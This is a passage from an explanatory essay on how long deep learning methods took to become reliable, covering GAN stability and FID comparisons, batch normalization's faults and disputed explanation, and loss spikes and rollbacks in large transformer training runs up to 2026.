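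### What a fair comparison found

Comparing variants required a better score. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, has become the usual one. It passes real and generated images through a trained image classifier and records the activity in one of its layers. It then summarises each set by its mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes how the features vary together, and calculates

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

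where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature, this is just the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and a collapsed generator gets the mean right but has a standard deviation of 0.5, the FID is 1.5² = 2.25. Lower is better, and FID can detect mode collapse even when every picture looks good. However, a program that simply stored the training images would score perfectly.

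Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, used FID to compare seven GAN variants on four collections of images. They gave every variant the same network design and 100 random hyperparameter settings per collection, then retrained the best setting 50 times with different seeds. Reproducing the work would take almost seven years on one graphics processor. With enough tuning most variants reached similar scores, and the researchers found no evidence that any of them consistently beat the non-saturating loss from 2014. These are the average FIDs for three of the seven:

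| Loss | MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating (2014) | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Wasserstein, clipped weights | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein, gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

The conclusion is a little harsher than the results justify. The Wasserstein loss with clipping scored at least slightly better than the 2014 loss on all four collections, and the gradient penalty nearly halved the FID on faces. But good settings for the clipped version carried over less well from one collection to another, which matters more to a newcomer than the best possible score. Even with the best settings, some variants collapsed severely or failed in up to 20% of runs, and the averages exclude these outliers.

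The settings that inventors recommended often weren't good enough either, so Lucic and colleagues concluded that users had to tune them. As with PPO, much of the apparent progress between 2014 and 2017 may have come from more tuning and computing power.

### Larger models and new failures

In 2018, Miyato and colleagues introduced spectral normalization, which divides each of the discriminator's weight matrices by the most it can stretch any input. This limits the discriminator's slope without a penalty that people have to tune. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2019) reproduced Miyato's results and recommended the non-saturating loss with spectral normalization as a default for new datasets. In one comparison, a user would have to try at least six settings with the gradient penalty to get an FID below 100, while two settings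 with spectral normalization gave a better result.

Even so, they found that no method fully solved the stability problem. The settings most researchers had adopted worked on some datasets but could fail completely on others. They also described an "embarrassingly large gap" between good and bad implementations of the same model.

Scaling up GANs then caused a failure that had not appeared in small models. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) started from a GAN that trained stably for a million steps. Raising the number of images per update from 256 to 2,048 improved the Inception score by 46%, but training collapsed after 732,000 steps. Wider networks produced better images but collapsed sooner, after about 295,000 steps. The resulting model, BigGAN, raised the best Inception score on ImageNet from 52.5 to 166.5.

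Brock and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse with Mescheder's R1 penalty. At the suggested strength it worked, but it lowered the Inception score by 45%. The weakest setting that still prevented sudden collapse lowered the score by 20%. They eventually let the models collapse and used a copy saved shortly beforehand. This is a sensible way to get good pictures, but someone has to monitor the training. The same design remained stable for hundreds of thousands of steps on a collection of 292 million images, so the problem may partly have been too little data. Nobody could have studied the collapse on small models, because the same settings were stable there.

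StyleGAN2, from December 2019, was the closest thing to a standard recipe, and its successors were still using its basic design years later. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) reports that it depended on many poorly understood tricks. One gives the discriminator a measure of how much the images in a batch differ, which makes mode collapse easier to detect. When Huang and colleagues removed all the special features from StyleGAN2, its FID on a collection of faces worsened from 7.52 to 12.46, but training remained stable.

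### R3GAN

Huang and colleagues wanted a GAN that needed no such tricks. Their model, R3GAN, uses a relativistic loss, which Jolicoeur-Martineau proposed in 2018. A classic discriminator scores each image separately, so the generator can succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary between real and fake. The relativistic loss instead depends on the difference between the scores of a generated image and a real one. This in effect puts a boundary near every real image, so the generator no longer benefits from leaving out some kinds of image. R3GAN combines this loss with R1 and a matching penalty, R2, on the discriminator's slope at generated images.

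They tested the loss on StackedMNIST, an artificial collection with exactly 1,000 modes, where a classifier can count how many the generator produces.

| Loss | Penalty on real images only | Penalty on real and generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | Diverged | 693 modes |
| Relativistic | Diverged | 1,000 modes |

The second penalty stopped the divergence and the relativistic loss stopped the mode collapse, so R3GAN needed both. Training diverged with R1 alone even though Mescheder's proof covers that case. Huang and colleagues think the proof's assumption fails early in training, when the networks are far from the solution and a penalty on real images barely affects how the discriminator treats generated ones. StyleGAN2 trained successfully with the classic loss and R1, so whether R1 is enough must depend partly on the network.

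On FFHQ-256, a collection of faces at 256 by 256 pixels, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. In shorter training runs that started from the stripped version of StyleGAN2, the new loss lowered the FID only from 12.46 to 11.65, and a modern network design then lowered it to 7.05. But Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss allowed them to modernise the network.

R3GAN is simpler than its predecessors, but it has not passed the test for a dependable default. Huang and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters and training schedule for their best results, and they report the finished model's scores without the spread across seeds. They also did not test it on high-resolution ImageNet images or on generating pictures from text.

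### After diffusion models took over

According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), GAN-like models were for a long time the best at generating images from text. Diffusion models then overtook them. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates a picture by starting with pure noise and removing the noise over many steps. It has no opponent, so its training target doesn't react to what it learns. In Huang's comparison on small ImageNet pictures, the 2021 diffusion model ADM has an FID of 2.91, while an improved version of BigGAN has 4.06. R3GAN later reached 2.09, slightly better than the 2.23 of EDM, a 2022 diffusion model.

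The date GANs became reliable is harder to determine because much of the field had moved on before the 2025 recipe appeared. The ten-year figure therefore probably overstates how long the work would have taken with constant effort. One could end the observation period in 2021 and treat GANs as a censored case, meaning they were not yet reliable when observation ended. If researchers had dropped GANs completely, there would be no later date to record, which is one way abandoned methods can bias a historical sample.

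People who just wanted a dependable image generator could switch to diffusion models instead of waiting for GANs to be fixed, but only because other people had already spent years working on diffusion. Radford and colleagues had cited a diffusion paper by Sohl-Dickstein and others in 2015, six years before diffusion models took the lead.

GANs are still in use. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (Sharma, 2023) described them as the most widely used generative models in practical computer vision, for tasks such as sharpening blurred photographs and filling in missing parts. They are also fast, because a GAN produces an image in one pass through the network, while a standard diffusion model may need dozens or hundreds. Adversarial losses are now often one part of a larger system. Many diffusion systems use one to train the part that turns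 a compressed image back into sharp pixels, and some developers use one to reduce a slow diffusion model to a few steps. Other losses usually guide the training in these systems too, so their success is weak evidence that the original two-network game is reliable.

### Dating the milestones

| Milestone | Date | Time since introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | June 2014 | – |
| Working demonstration | November 2015, with DCGAN | 1 year 5 months |
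| Independent reproduction | By November 2015 at the latest | 1 year 5 months |
| Dependable default, early date | December 2019, with StyleGAN2 | 5 years 6 months |
| Dependable default, late date | January 2025, with R3GAN, if tests confirm it | 10 years 7 months |
| Explanation | Partial since January 2018 | 3 years 7 months for the partial account |

The working demonstration dates to June 2014 if small, blurry images of digits count as valuable. The date of reproduction is also debatable, because Radford and colleagues, a separate team, made adversarial training work but used different networks and images.

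The early date for a dependable default is generous. StyleGAN2 gave outsiders working code and a design they built on successfully, but mostly for collections of similar images such as faces, and it still missed 60 of the 1,000 modes on StackedMNIST. April 2017, the date for the Wasserstein loss with gradient penalty, is too early because Lucic found that users still had to tune. R3GAN has not yet met the standard for the late date, so a strict judge would say that GANs have never had a dependable default.

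A shortage of researchers can't explain much of this delay. *Statistical inference for generative adversarial networks and other minimax problems* (2021) notes that the 2014 paper received more than 10,000 citations in 2020 alone. Most of those papers probably used GANs or mentioned them in passing, but stability was also a popular research topic with many competing proposals. Some repairs came quickly once someone had identified the problem. For example, the gradient penalty replaced weight clipping within three months. Other repairs had to wait for earlier progress. BigGAN's collapses appeared only after smaller models had become stable enough to scale up.

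## Why did batch normalization work at once and stay unexplained?

Batch normalization is a small step added between the layers of a network. It had been public for only nine months when the DCGAN team used it to get deep generators to start learning, and other teams could rely on it in image classifiers within about a year. But its inventors' explanation of why it works was probably wrong, and researchers were still reporting new faults in 2026.

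### Normalizing four numbers

Networks usually train on a batch of examples at a time. For each example, every unit in the network outputs a number called its activation. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed rescaling each unit's activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the batch. An activation x becomes

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

and the next part of the network receives

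y = γx̂ + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance over the batch, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β along with its other parameters.

Suppose a unit outputs 3, 5, 5 and 11 for a batch of four images. The mean is 6, and the squared distances from it are 9, 1, 1 and 25, which average 9. The standard deviation is therefore 3, and the normalized values are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. If training sets γ to 3 and β to 6, the original numbers come back, so the step doesn't restrict what the network can compute.

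In their first experiments, Ioffe and Szegedy calculated the mean and variance outside the gradient step, and the model diverged. A gradient step could increase a layer's bias, but the normalization would then subtract the increase, so the bias would keep growing while the loss stayed the same. They solved this by making the normalization part of the network, so the gradient takes it into account.

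They then tested the method on Inception, a Google image classifier, using the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

| Version of Inception | Steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With other changes and 5 times the learning rate | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| With other changes and 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

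The paper's best-known result, a 14-fold cut in training steps, comes from the third row. Batch normalization alone cut the steps by a little more than half. The other changes included distorting the training images less and removing dropout, an older technique that randomly switches off units. Most of the speed-up still depended on batch normalization, because without it the network's parameters overflowed at five times the original learning rate. According to *BatchNorm ten years on*, a viewer's notes on a 2025 talk by Ioffe, training time fell from thirty days to fifteen and then to three.

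A combination of six batch-normalized networks set a record on ImageNet. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for 4.82% of the test images, compared with 4.94% for the previous best system. The combination was also more accurate than people were estimated to be.

### Adoption in image networks

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) appeared ten months later and introduced ResNet, a design for very deep image networks. ResNet used batch normalization after every convolution, the operation that scans an image for local patterns. Earlier designs had worked poorly beyond about 20 layers, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists batch normalization among the reasons ResNet could have more than 50.

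Batch normalization then spread to other image tasks. *Beyond a Gaussian Denoiser* (2016) describes its first use in convolutional networks that remove noise from images. Combined with a ResNet-style design, it made training fast and stable. In February 2017, Ioffe called it part of the standard toolkit. A few months later, *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) reported that it had replaced older normalization layers, but that where to put it, and why, was "still open".

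Batch normalization had practical advantages over deep reinforcement learning and GANs, besides the fixed labels of image classification. A team could add the new layers to a network that already worked and see whether the loss fell faster. The layers also made training less sensitive to the learning rate and starting weights, so newcomers had less to tune.

### Faults that appeared in use

A batch-normalized network's output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. If the 11 in the earlier example were a 7, the mean would be 5 and both fives would become 0 instead of −0.33. Ioffe and Szegedy considered this useful because the randomness seemed to help the network perform well on new images. This dependence caused several problems outside ordinary image classification.

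The first problems came from networks that read text or other sequences one item at a time. Sequences vary in length, so batch normalization needs separate statistics for every position, and it has none for positions beyond the longest training sequence. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) pointed out that it also fails with a batch of one, because a single number minus its own mean is always 0. In *Layer Normalization* (2016), Ba, Kiros and Hinton instead calculated the mean and variance over all the units in a layer for a single example, which removes the dependence on other examples. Layer normalization later became standard in transformers, but it was less accurate than batch normalization for image networks.

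Another fault is a mismatch between training and use. A finished network may have to classify one image at a time, so it normalizes with averages stored during training. Suppose the stored mean is 5 and the stored standard deviation is 2. An activation of 5 became −0.33 in the training batch above but becomes 0 in use, so later layers receive a different number from the one they were trained on.

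Ioffe (2017), in *Batch Renormalization*, corrected this by adding two terms:

x̂ = ((x − μ) / σ) r + d

where r is the batch's standard deviation divided by the stored one, and d is the difference between the batch mean and the stored mean, divided by the stored standard deviation. In the example, r is 3/2 and d is (6 − 5)/2, so the −0.33 becomes −0.33 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 0, as in use. The gradient calculation treats r and d as constants, which avoids the runaway growth that Ioffe and Szegedy had seen in 2015.

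Ioffe also found that a network could learn to rely on the other examples in its batch. In one experiment, every batch contained pairs of images with the same label. The batch-normalized network got 67% of single test images right, but 76.5% when the test batches also contained pairs. It had apparently learned to use the partner image as a clue. Batch renormalization raised the score on single images to 78.5%, the same as with ordinary batches.

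Small batches remained a problem, because a mean over two or four images is a noisy estimate. Batch renormalization reduced the damage but didn't remove it. Systems that locate objects in high-resolution pictures often had memory for only one or two images per processor, so their developers froze the normalization instead of training with it. Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, divided a layer's channels, each of which records one kind of pattern across the image, into 32 groups, and normalized each group within a single image. They compared the two methods on ImageNet with a 50-layer ResNet:

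| Images per processor | Error with batch normalization | Error with group normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23.6% | 24.1% |
| 8 | 24.8% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 27.3% | 24.2% |
| 2 | 34.7% | 24.1% |

Batch normalization was still slightly better with 32 images per processor, so people with enough memory had little reason to switch.

A related leak appeared in networks that learn from unlabelled images by matching two altered versions of the same image. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) reports that the network reached a low loss without learning good features, possibly because the batch statistics revealed which versions belonged together. Shuffling the images so that the two versions were normalized in different batches fixed the problem. Because a low loss is normally a good sign, a team that looked only at the loss could easily have missed this failure.

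*Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) reviewed these problems and concluded that the ordinary method still works remarkably well in supervised training when the batch size is suitable and the examples are independent. Researchers have found more faults since. In 2026, eleven years after the method was introduced, *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* reported notable privacy weaknesses in batch-normalized networks across a range of designs and datasets.

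### The dispute over why it works

Ioffe and Szegedy attributed slow training to what they called internal covariate shift. When a network's early layers change, the distribution of inputs to its later layers changes too, so the later layers have to keep readjusting. Batch normalization was supposed to help by holding the mean and variance of those inputs steady. As evidence, they showed that a typical unit's inputs were more stable with batch normalization in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network also learned faster, but this didn't establish that the stability was the reason.

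In a December 2017 talk at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, Google researcher Ali Rahimi criticized the field's reliance on such explanations. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) quotes the talk's central line, "Machine learning has become alchemy." Alchemists had discovered real medicines and ways to work metal, but their theories were false. Rahimi was uneasy about healthcare and public debate relying on methods with similarly weak foundations.

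Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He pointed out that engineers built telescopes before there was a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also warned that researchers had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years because they lacked theoretical guarantees, even though they worked.

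Rahimi and his co-author Benjamin Recht clarified in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they wanted better experiments more than new mathematics. They added that Rahimi had accidentally left out a sentence praising batch normalization: "But it works amazingly well in practice." They also corrected one of the talk's examples of unstable training, in which they had mistaken a software bug for a fragile method. A rounding change had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, which caused divisions by zero.

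LeCun's examples are good evidence that people can use a method before they understand it, but they don't show that an untested explanation is harmless. Rahimi and Recht's request for simple experiments was reasonable, and such an experiment appeared five months after the talk.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, deliberately reintroduced the shift in layer inputs by adding random noise after each normalization step in an image classifier. The noise had a different mean and variance at every training step, which made the later layers' inputs less stable than in a network without batch normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the ordinary batch-normalized one, and much better than the unnormalized one. The same amount of noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all.

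Because the mean and variance may be the wrong measure of shift, Santurkar and colleagues also used a measure based on gradients. They compared a layer's gradient G with its gradient G′ after all the earlier layers had been updated, and defined the shift as the size of the difference, ‖G − G′‖. By this measure, batch normalization often increased the shift. The precise definition also addressed a complaint in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) that the original account used terms too vague to be clearly true or false.

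Santurkar and colleagues argue that batch normalization works because it makes the loss smoother. When the gradient changes less from one point to the next, it stays accurate over a longer step, so training can use a higher learning rate. They found that gradients early in training were almost 100 times as predictable with batch normalization as without it. They also proved that it smooths the loss under certain assumptions.

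This explanation is probably closer to the truth, but it is incomplete. Several other normalization methods smoothed the loss about as much, so smoothing doesn't explain what is special about batches. It also explains training speed better than accuracy on new images. In Wu and He's comparison with 32 images per processor, group normalization fitted the training images better but did slightly worse on new ones, which they attributed to the missing batch noise. *NeurIPS 2018 Debrief Batch Normalization Uncovered* covers another account, by Bjorck and colleagues, in which the benefit comes from the larger learning rates themselves. The two accounts are compatible, since a smoother loss is one reason larger rates might work.

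The original explanation is still taught, although it is doubtful. *Introduction to Computer Vision*, from September 2026, says that later layers are "constantly chasing a moving target" without batch normalization. The explanation was also useful, because Ba and colleagues designed layer normalization partly to reduce the same shift.

### Networks without normalization

In July 2025, Ioffe and Szegedy received the Test of Time Award at ICML, another leading conference. The award talk, listed in SlidesLive's *Batch Normalization* (2025), was subtitled "the right, the wrong, and the unexpected".

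By then, researchers were questioning whether networks need normalization at all. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaced each normalization layer with

DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β

where the network learns α, γ and β. The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With α = 0.5, an input of 1 becomes 0.46 and an input of 10 becomes almost exactly 1. The formula uses no mean or variance, yet transformers trained with it matched or beat the normalized versions. *SCALAR* (2025) suggests that normalization in transformers may help mainly by squashing extreme values.

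*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) found a better function, Derf, which outperformed layer normalization on images, speech and DNA sequences. These results concern transformers, which mostly use layer normalization, so they are only indirect evidence about batch normalization in image networks. But they make it less likely that stable means and variances are essential.

### Dating the milestones

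| Milestone | Date | Time since introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | February 2015 | – |
| Working demonstration | February 2015, on ImageNet | None |
| Independent reproduction | By December 2015, if successful use in a new network counts | 10 months |
| Dependable default | About early 2016, for image networks with large batches of independent examples | About 1 year |
| Explanation | Partial since May 2018 | 3 years 3 months for the partial account |

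The reproduction date relies on a lenient standard, because the ResNet team used batch normalization without repeating the original speed test. The date for a dependable default is based on how widely and successfully people used the method, since nobody at the time seems to have run a test like Tanaka and Mahmood's, with 100 runs per task. That date also applies only to the first setting. People who had to train with two images per processor had to wait until March 2018 and then use group normalization instead.

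Batch normalization became dependable without a correct explanation, but working well in one setting gave little indication of where it would fail. The formula was more useful than the theory for predicting these failures, because it showed from the start that each output depended on the rest of the batch. Even so, people mostly discovered the consequences of this dependence by trying the method on new problems.

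Much of the three-year wait for a better explanation was avoidable. Santurkar and colleagues' noise experiment used a standard network and a small image dataset, so other researchers could have run it in 2015. Some of the faults took longer to find because they didn't matter at first. The leak between matched images, for example, mattered only once researchers were training networks to match them.

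## How long did transformers take to train without trouble?

The transformer is the network design behind today's language models. Small transformers became fairly easy to train within three years of the design's introduction. The largest ones are still difficult to train, and in November 2026 engineers reported a run that they had to rewind 40 times. Some of the problems had not appeared in smaller models, so a training method that works at one size may fail at a larger one.

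### Attention and the residual block

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for translation. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers (512 of them in the standard version). Tokens exchange information through attention. For every token, the network computes three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. To update one token, it compares that token's query with every token's key by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. The full calculation is

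Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each key. The numbers inside the brackets are the attention logits. Softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to 1, and the update is the weighted average of the values. Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 67%, 24% and 9%.

If the logits were 20, 10 and 0 instead, the first token would get 99.995% of the weight. Small changes to the logits would hardly affect the output, so the gradient would be close to zero and training could barely correct the logits. Vaswani and colleagues divided the logits by √d to avoid this. If the entries of the queries and keys are random with a variance of 1, their products add up to a number with a variance of d. With d = 64, its typical size is about 8, and the division brings it back to about 1. This argument only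 applies to the start of training, when the parameters are still random.

After attention, each token goes through a small feed-forward network. Both steps have a residual connection, which adds the step's output to its input instead of replacing it. Layer normalization, the variant of batch normalization that works on one example at a time, then rescales the sum:

new x = LayerNorm(x + F(x))

where F is either the attention step or the feed-forward step.

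The transformer gave strong results immediately. The larger of two versions scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, more than 2 points above the best earlier system. It trained in three and a half days on eight graphics processors.

### Warm-up and the position of the normalization

The 2017 transformer needed an unusual learning rate schedule. For a width of 512 and 4,000 warm-up steps, the learning rate at step s was

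η = (1/√512) × min(1/√s, s/4000^1.5)

The learning rate starts below 0.0000002, rises in a straight line to a peak of about 0.0007 at step 4,000, and then falls slowly to 0.00014 at step 100,000. Most other networks could start with a fairly high rate and lower it over time.

Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of this warm-up in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*. Their transformer scored about 34 BLEU on a small German-to-English dataset with the full warm-up and 8.45 without it. A shorter warm-up of 500 steps gave 31.16 when the peak learning rate was 0.0005, but only 2.77 when it was 0.001. Newcomers therefore had to tune the warm-up length and the peak learning rate together.

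Xiong and colleagues traced the problem to where layer normalization was placed. Layer normalization divides by the size of its input, so a larger input means a smaller gradient. The original post-norm arrangement rescales the numbers after every residual connection, so the input to the last normalization does not grow with the network's depth, and the gradients near the output are large at the start of training. A high learning rate then makes the first updates too big.

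The alternative, pre-norm, moves the normalization inside the residual branch:

new x = x + F(LayerNorm(x))

In a pre-norm network, x passes from layer to layer without rescaling, and every layer adds something to it, so it grows with depth. The final normalization before the prediction therefore divides by a larger number in deeper networks. Xiong and colleagues proved that, with L layers, this lowers the upper limit on the last layer's gradient by a factor of √L, or 10 for a network of 100 layers. Consistent with this, they measured a gradient that fell with depth in pre-norm networks but stayed at about 1.6 in post-norm networks of every depth they tried.

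Pre-norm transformers reached about 34 BLEU without warm-up and in fewer passes through the data. Xiong and colleagues also trained a pre-norm BERT without warm-up at a learning rate of 0.0003, a rate at which the post-norm version diverged.

Other teams had already used pre-norm for deeper models, but they had kept the warm-up. The theory showed that they could drop it, at least in models of this size. The theory may be wrong, though. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes a rival account in which large gradients are not the direct cause. In that account, post-norm networks depend more heavily on F, so their output shifts too much early in training. In both accounts, the trouble comes from post-norm, so practitioners could switch to pre-norm without knowing which was right.

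### Two large runs in 2022

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 processors. Meta took most hyperparameters from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model of the same size, partly to reduce the risk of instability. It also left out some collections of text that had caused jumps in the gradient of a much smaller model, but training was still unstable.

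*Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022), a set of unofficial notes on a workshop where Zhang spoke, reports that the OPT-175B team had five engineers and three months of computer time. The team calculated that training would take 33 days, but made about ten false starts in the first month. The main run then lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, according to *opt 175b*, a page of technical notes that gives the share of productive time as 52% to 59%.

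Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts, but hardware failures caused them, so the restarts are not evidence that transformers were unreliable. The loss also diverged, though they don't report how often. When it did, the engineers lowered the learning rate and went back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the run. They chose checkpoints after which the activations in the last layer would shrink instead of growing without limit. Early in the run, they also lowered the gradient clipping threshold, the size above which gradients are scaled down, from 1.0 to 0.3. They tried plain gradient descent too, but progress stalled and they switched back. According to Teague's notes, the team had no formal process for experiments and made most decisions by debate.

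Size was not the only factor. The same notes mention that a 66-billion-parameter model was even less stable than the 175-billion one.

Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, had roughly twenty loss spikes (sudden jumps in the loss) during training despite gradient clipping, according to *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026). Engineers dealt with a spike by restarting from about 100 steps before it and skipping the next 200 to 500 batches of data, according to *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023). When they later put the skipped batches back through the model, no spike occurred, so the spikes depended on the state of the network at that moment as well as on the data. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) similarly distinguishes the immediate trigger of a spike from the underlying instability that makes a model susceptible.

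Google could not tune PaLM by trial and error at full size, because a single run took about two months. Teague's notes describe experiments on a model with 62 billion parameters, but these did not settle how to adapt the learning rate to a model almost nine times as large.

### Attention logits that grow during training

Early in 2023, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues identified one cause of divergence in large transformers (*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*). They were building an image model more than five times as large as the previous record for its type. At around 8 billion parameters, training diverged after a few thousand steps because the attention logits had become so large that each token gave almost all its attention weight to a single other token.

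The division by √d was supposed to prevent this failure. It sets the right scale at the start, but queries and keys can both grow during training, and doubling both makes the logits four times as large.

Dehghani and colleagues fixed this by applying layer normalization to the queries and keys before comparing them. Each normalized query or key, a list of d numbers, has length √d, so the dot product of a query and a key is at most d, and dividing by √d leaves a logit of at most √d. With d = 64, no logit can exceed 8 unless the network learns a larger scale for the normalized numbers. The 8-billion-parameter model then trained without diverging.

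### Reproducing large failures in small models

Few teams can afford to study a failure that appears only at 8 billion parameters. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that small models trained at high learning rates show some of the same failures as large models. Without normalized queries and keys, larger models diverged at lower learning rates, so a large model can fail even at a normal learning rate.

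They also reproduced a failure known from PaLM, in which the network's scores for possible next tokens drift towards large negative values. It occurred in a model with only 2.4 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1. PaLM's remedy, z-loss, adds a small penalty that keeps these scores in a normal range, and it worked in the small models too.

To compare recipes, Wortsman and colleagues trained each model at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. They then calculated

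sensitivity = average of [min(final loss, starting loss) − best loss]

where the best loss is the lowest that any of the seven rates achieved. A recipe that works equally well at every rate scores 0. The minimum stops one diverged run from dominating the average. Normalized queries and keys lowered the sensitivity so much that a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully at a rate of 0.3, over 400 times the 2017 peak. But sensitivity still rose with model size. Longer warm-up reduced it, most clearly in the larger models, so warm-up was useful again even though these were pre-norm networks.

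Small models can also be used to predict instability in larger ones. Wortsman and colleagues measured how attention logits grew with model size, predicted that a larger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, and confirmed the prediction by training one. This is much better than discovering the problem halfway through a two-month run. However, they already knew to measure attention logits, and they studied slow divergence rather than loss spikes, which were PaLM's main problem.

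### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small feed-forward networks, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This saves computation but creates new ways to fail. In the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the first few runs looked normal until the router began to use some experts much more than others and the loss stopped improving. Fixes helped for a while, but the same failure kept returning. The engineers had little time, so they applied six changes at once. One of these, z-loss, had no effect because a bug set its strength to zero.

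Some teams have had much less trouble. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a single loss spike in the entire run, after its developers built detailed monitoring of each expert. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports that its developers never had to return to an earlier checkpoint or reduce the learning rate, although they did intervene during the run by limiting activations after they saw obvious spikes. They traced most spikes to extreme activations and to rounding in a 16-bit number format, which cannot represent large whole numbers exactly (it stores 257 as 256). Rounding can also make two experts' scores equal and change which one the router picks.

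Other teams still struggled. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on a model with about 300 billion parameters, reports that spikes were difficult to eliminate. The model's developers programmed the system to skip any update that caused a spike and retry the data in a later batch. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on a 1.6-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports "notable instability challenges". Returning to a checkpoint stopped the spikes only temporarily.

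DeepSeek's engineers found two remedies. After a spike, the system rewinds training a short way and temporarily uses an older copy of the parameters to pick experts, which breaks a feedback loop between the router and extreme activations. They also limited two numbers that the feed-forward step multiplies together, so that their product stays within about 100. They say there is still no full theoretical explanation of why either remedy works.

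The most detailed record is *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes six models. The team counted a rollback whenever training resumed from a checkpoint earlier than the latest one.

| Parameters | Training steps | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 0.6 million | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3.7 billion | 1.1 million | 1 | 0.1 |
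| 7 billion | 1.1 million | 43 | 3.9 |
| 32 billion | 1.1 million | 13 | 1.2 |
| 36 billion (mixture of experts) | 1.1 million | 5 | 0.5 |
| 375 billion (mixture of experts) | 0.45 million | 40 | 8.9 |

The largest model had by far the highest rollback rate, but the rate did not rise steadily with size. The 7-billion-parameter model needed more than three times as many rollbacks as the 32-billion one, although both used the same data in the same order and hyperparameters from the same scaling rule. A team that had tested only the 3.7-billion model would have expected almost no trouble with the 7-billion or 32-billion model.

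In the largest run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The system resumed from step 199,500, but the spike kept returning at nearly the same place until the system went back to step 196,000. More spikes appeared about a thousand steps later, and the system restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times before going back to an earlier one worked. The size of the gradient was not a useful warning sign until the last ten steps before a spike.

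### Why the loss spikes

The simplest model of a loss spike has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and trains their product to match a target. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses it to show how a spike can both start and end. Each step overshoots when

η(w₁² + w₂²) > 2

where w₁² + w₂² measures how steeply the loss curves. With η = 0.95, the limit on this sum is 2/0.95, about 2.11. If training starts above the limit, the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The large steps also change w₁ and w₂, and training settles where the sum is 2.01, just inside the limit. The loss therefore recovers without help, as it does after many brief spikes in real runs.

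It is still unknown whether spikes in large language models work this way. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* lists the question as open, along with two other possible mechanisms. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* attributes the spikes to Adam, the standard method for adjusting each parameter's step size, because it was the only element common to all the large runs the paper examined. The rounding errors in *InfiX-V1* suggest that spikes in different runs may have different causes.

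### Dating the milestones

Small transformers, with up to about a billion parameters, became reliable long before the largest ones, so the two groups need separate dates.

| Milestone | Small models | Largest runs of each period |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | June 2017 | June 2017 |
| Working demonstration | June 2017, on translation | 2020, with GPT-3 |
| Independent reproduction | By the end of 2018 | May 2022, with OPT-175B |
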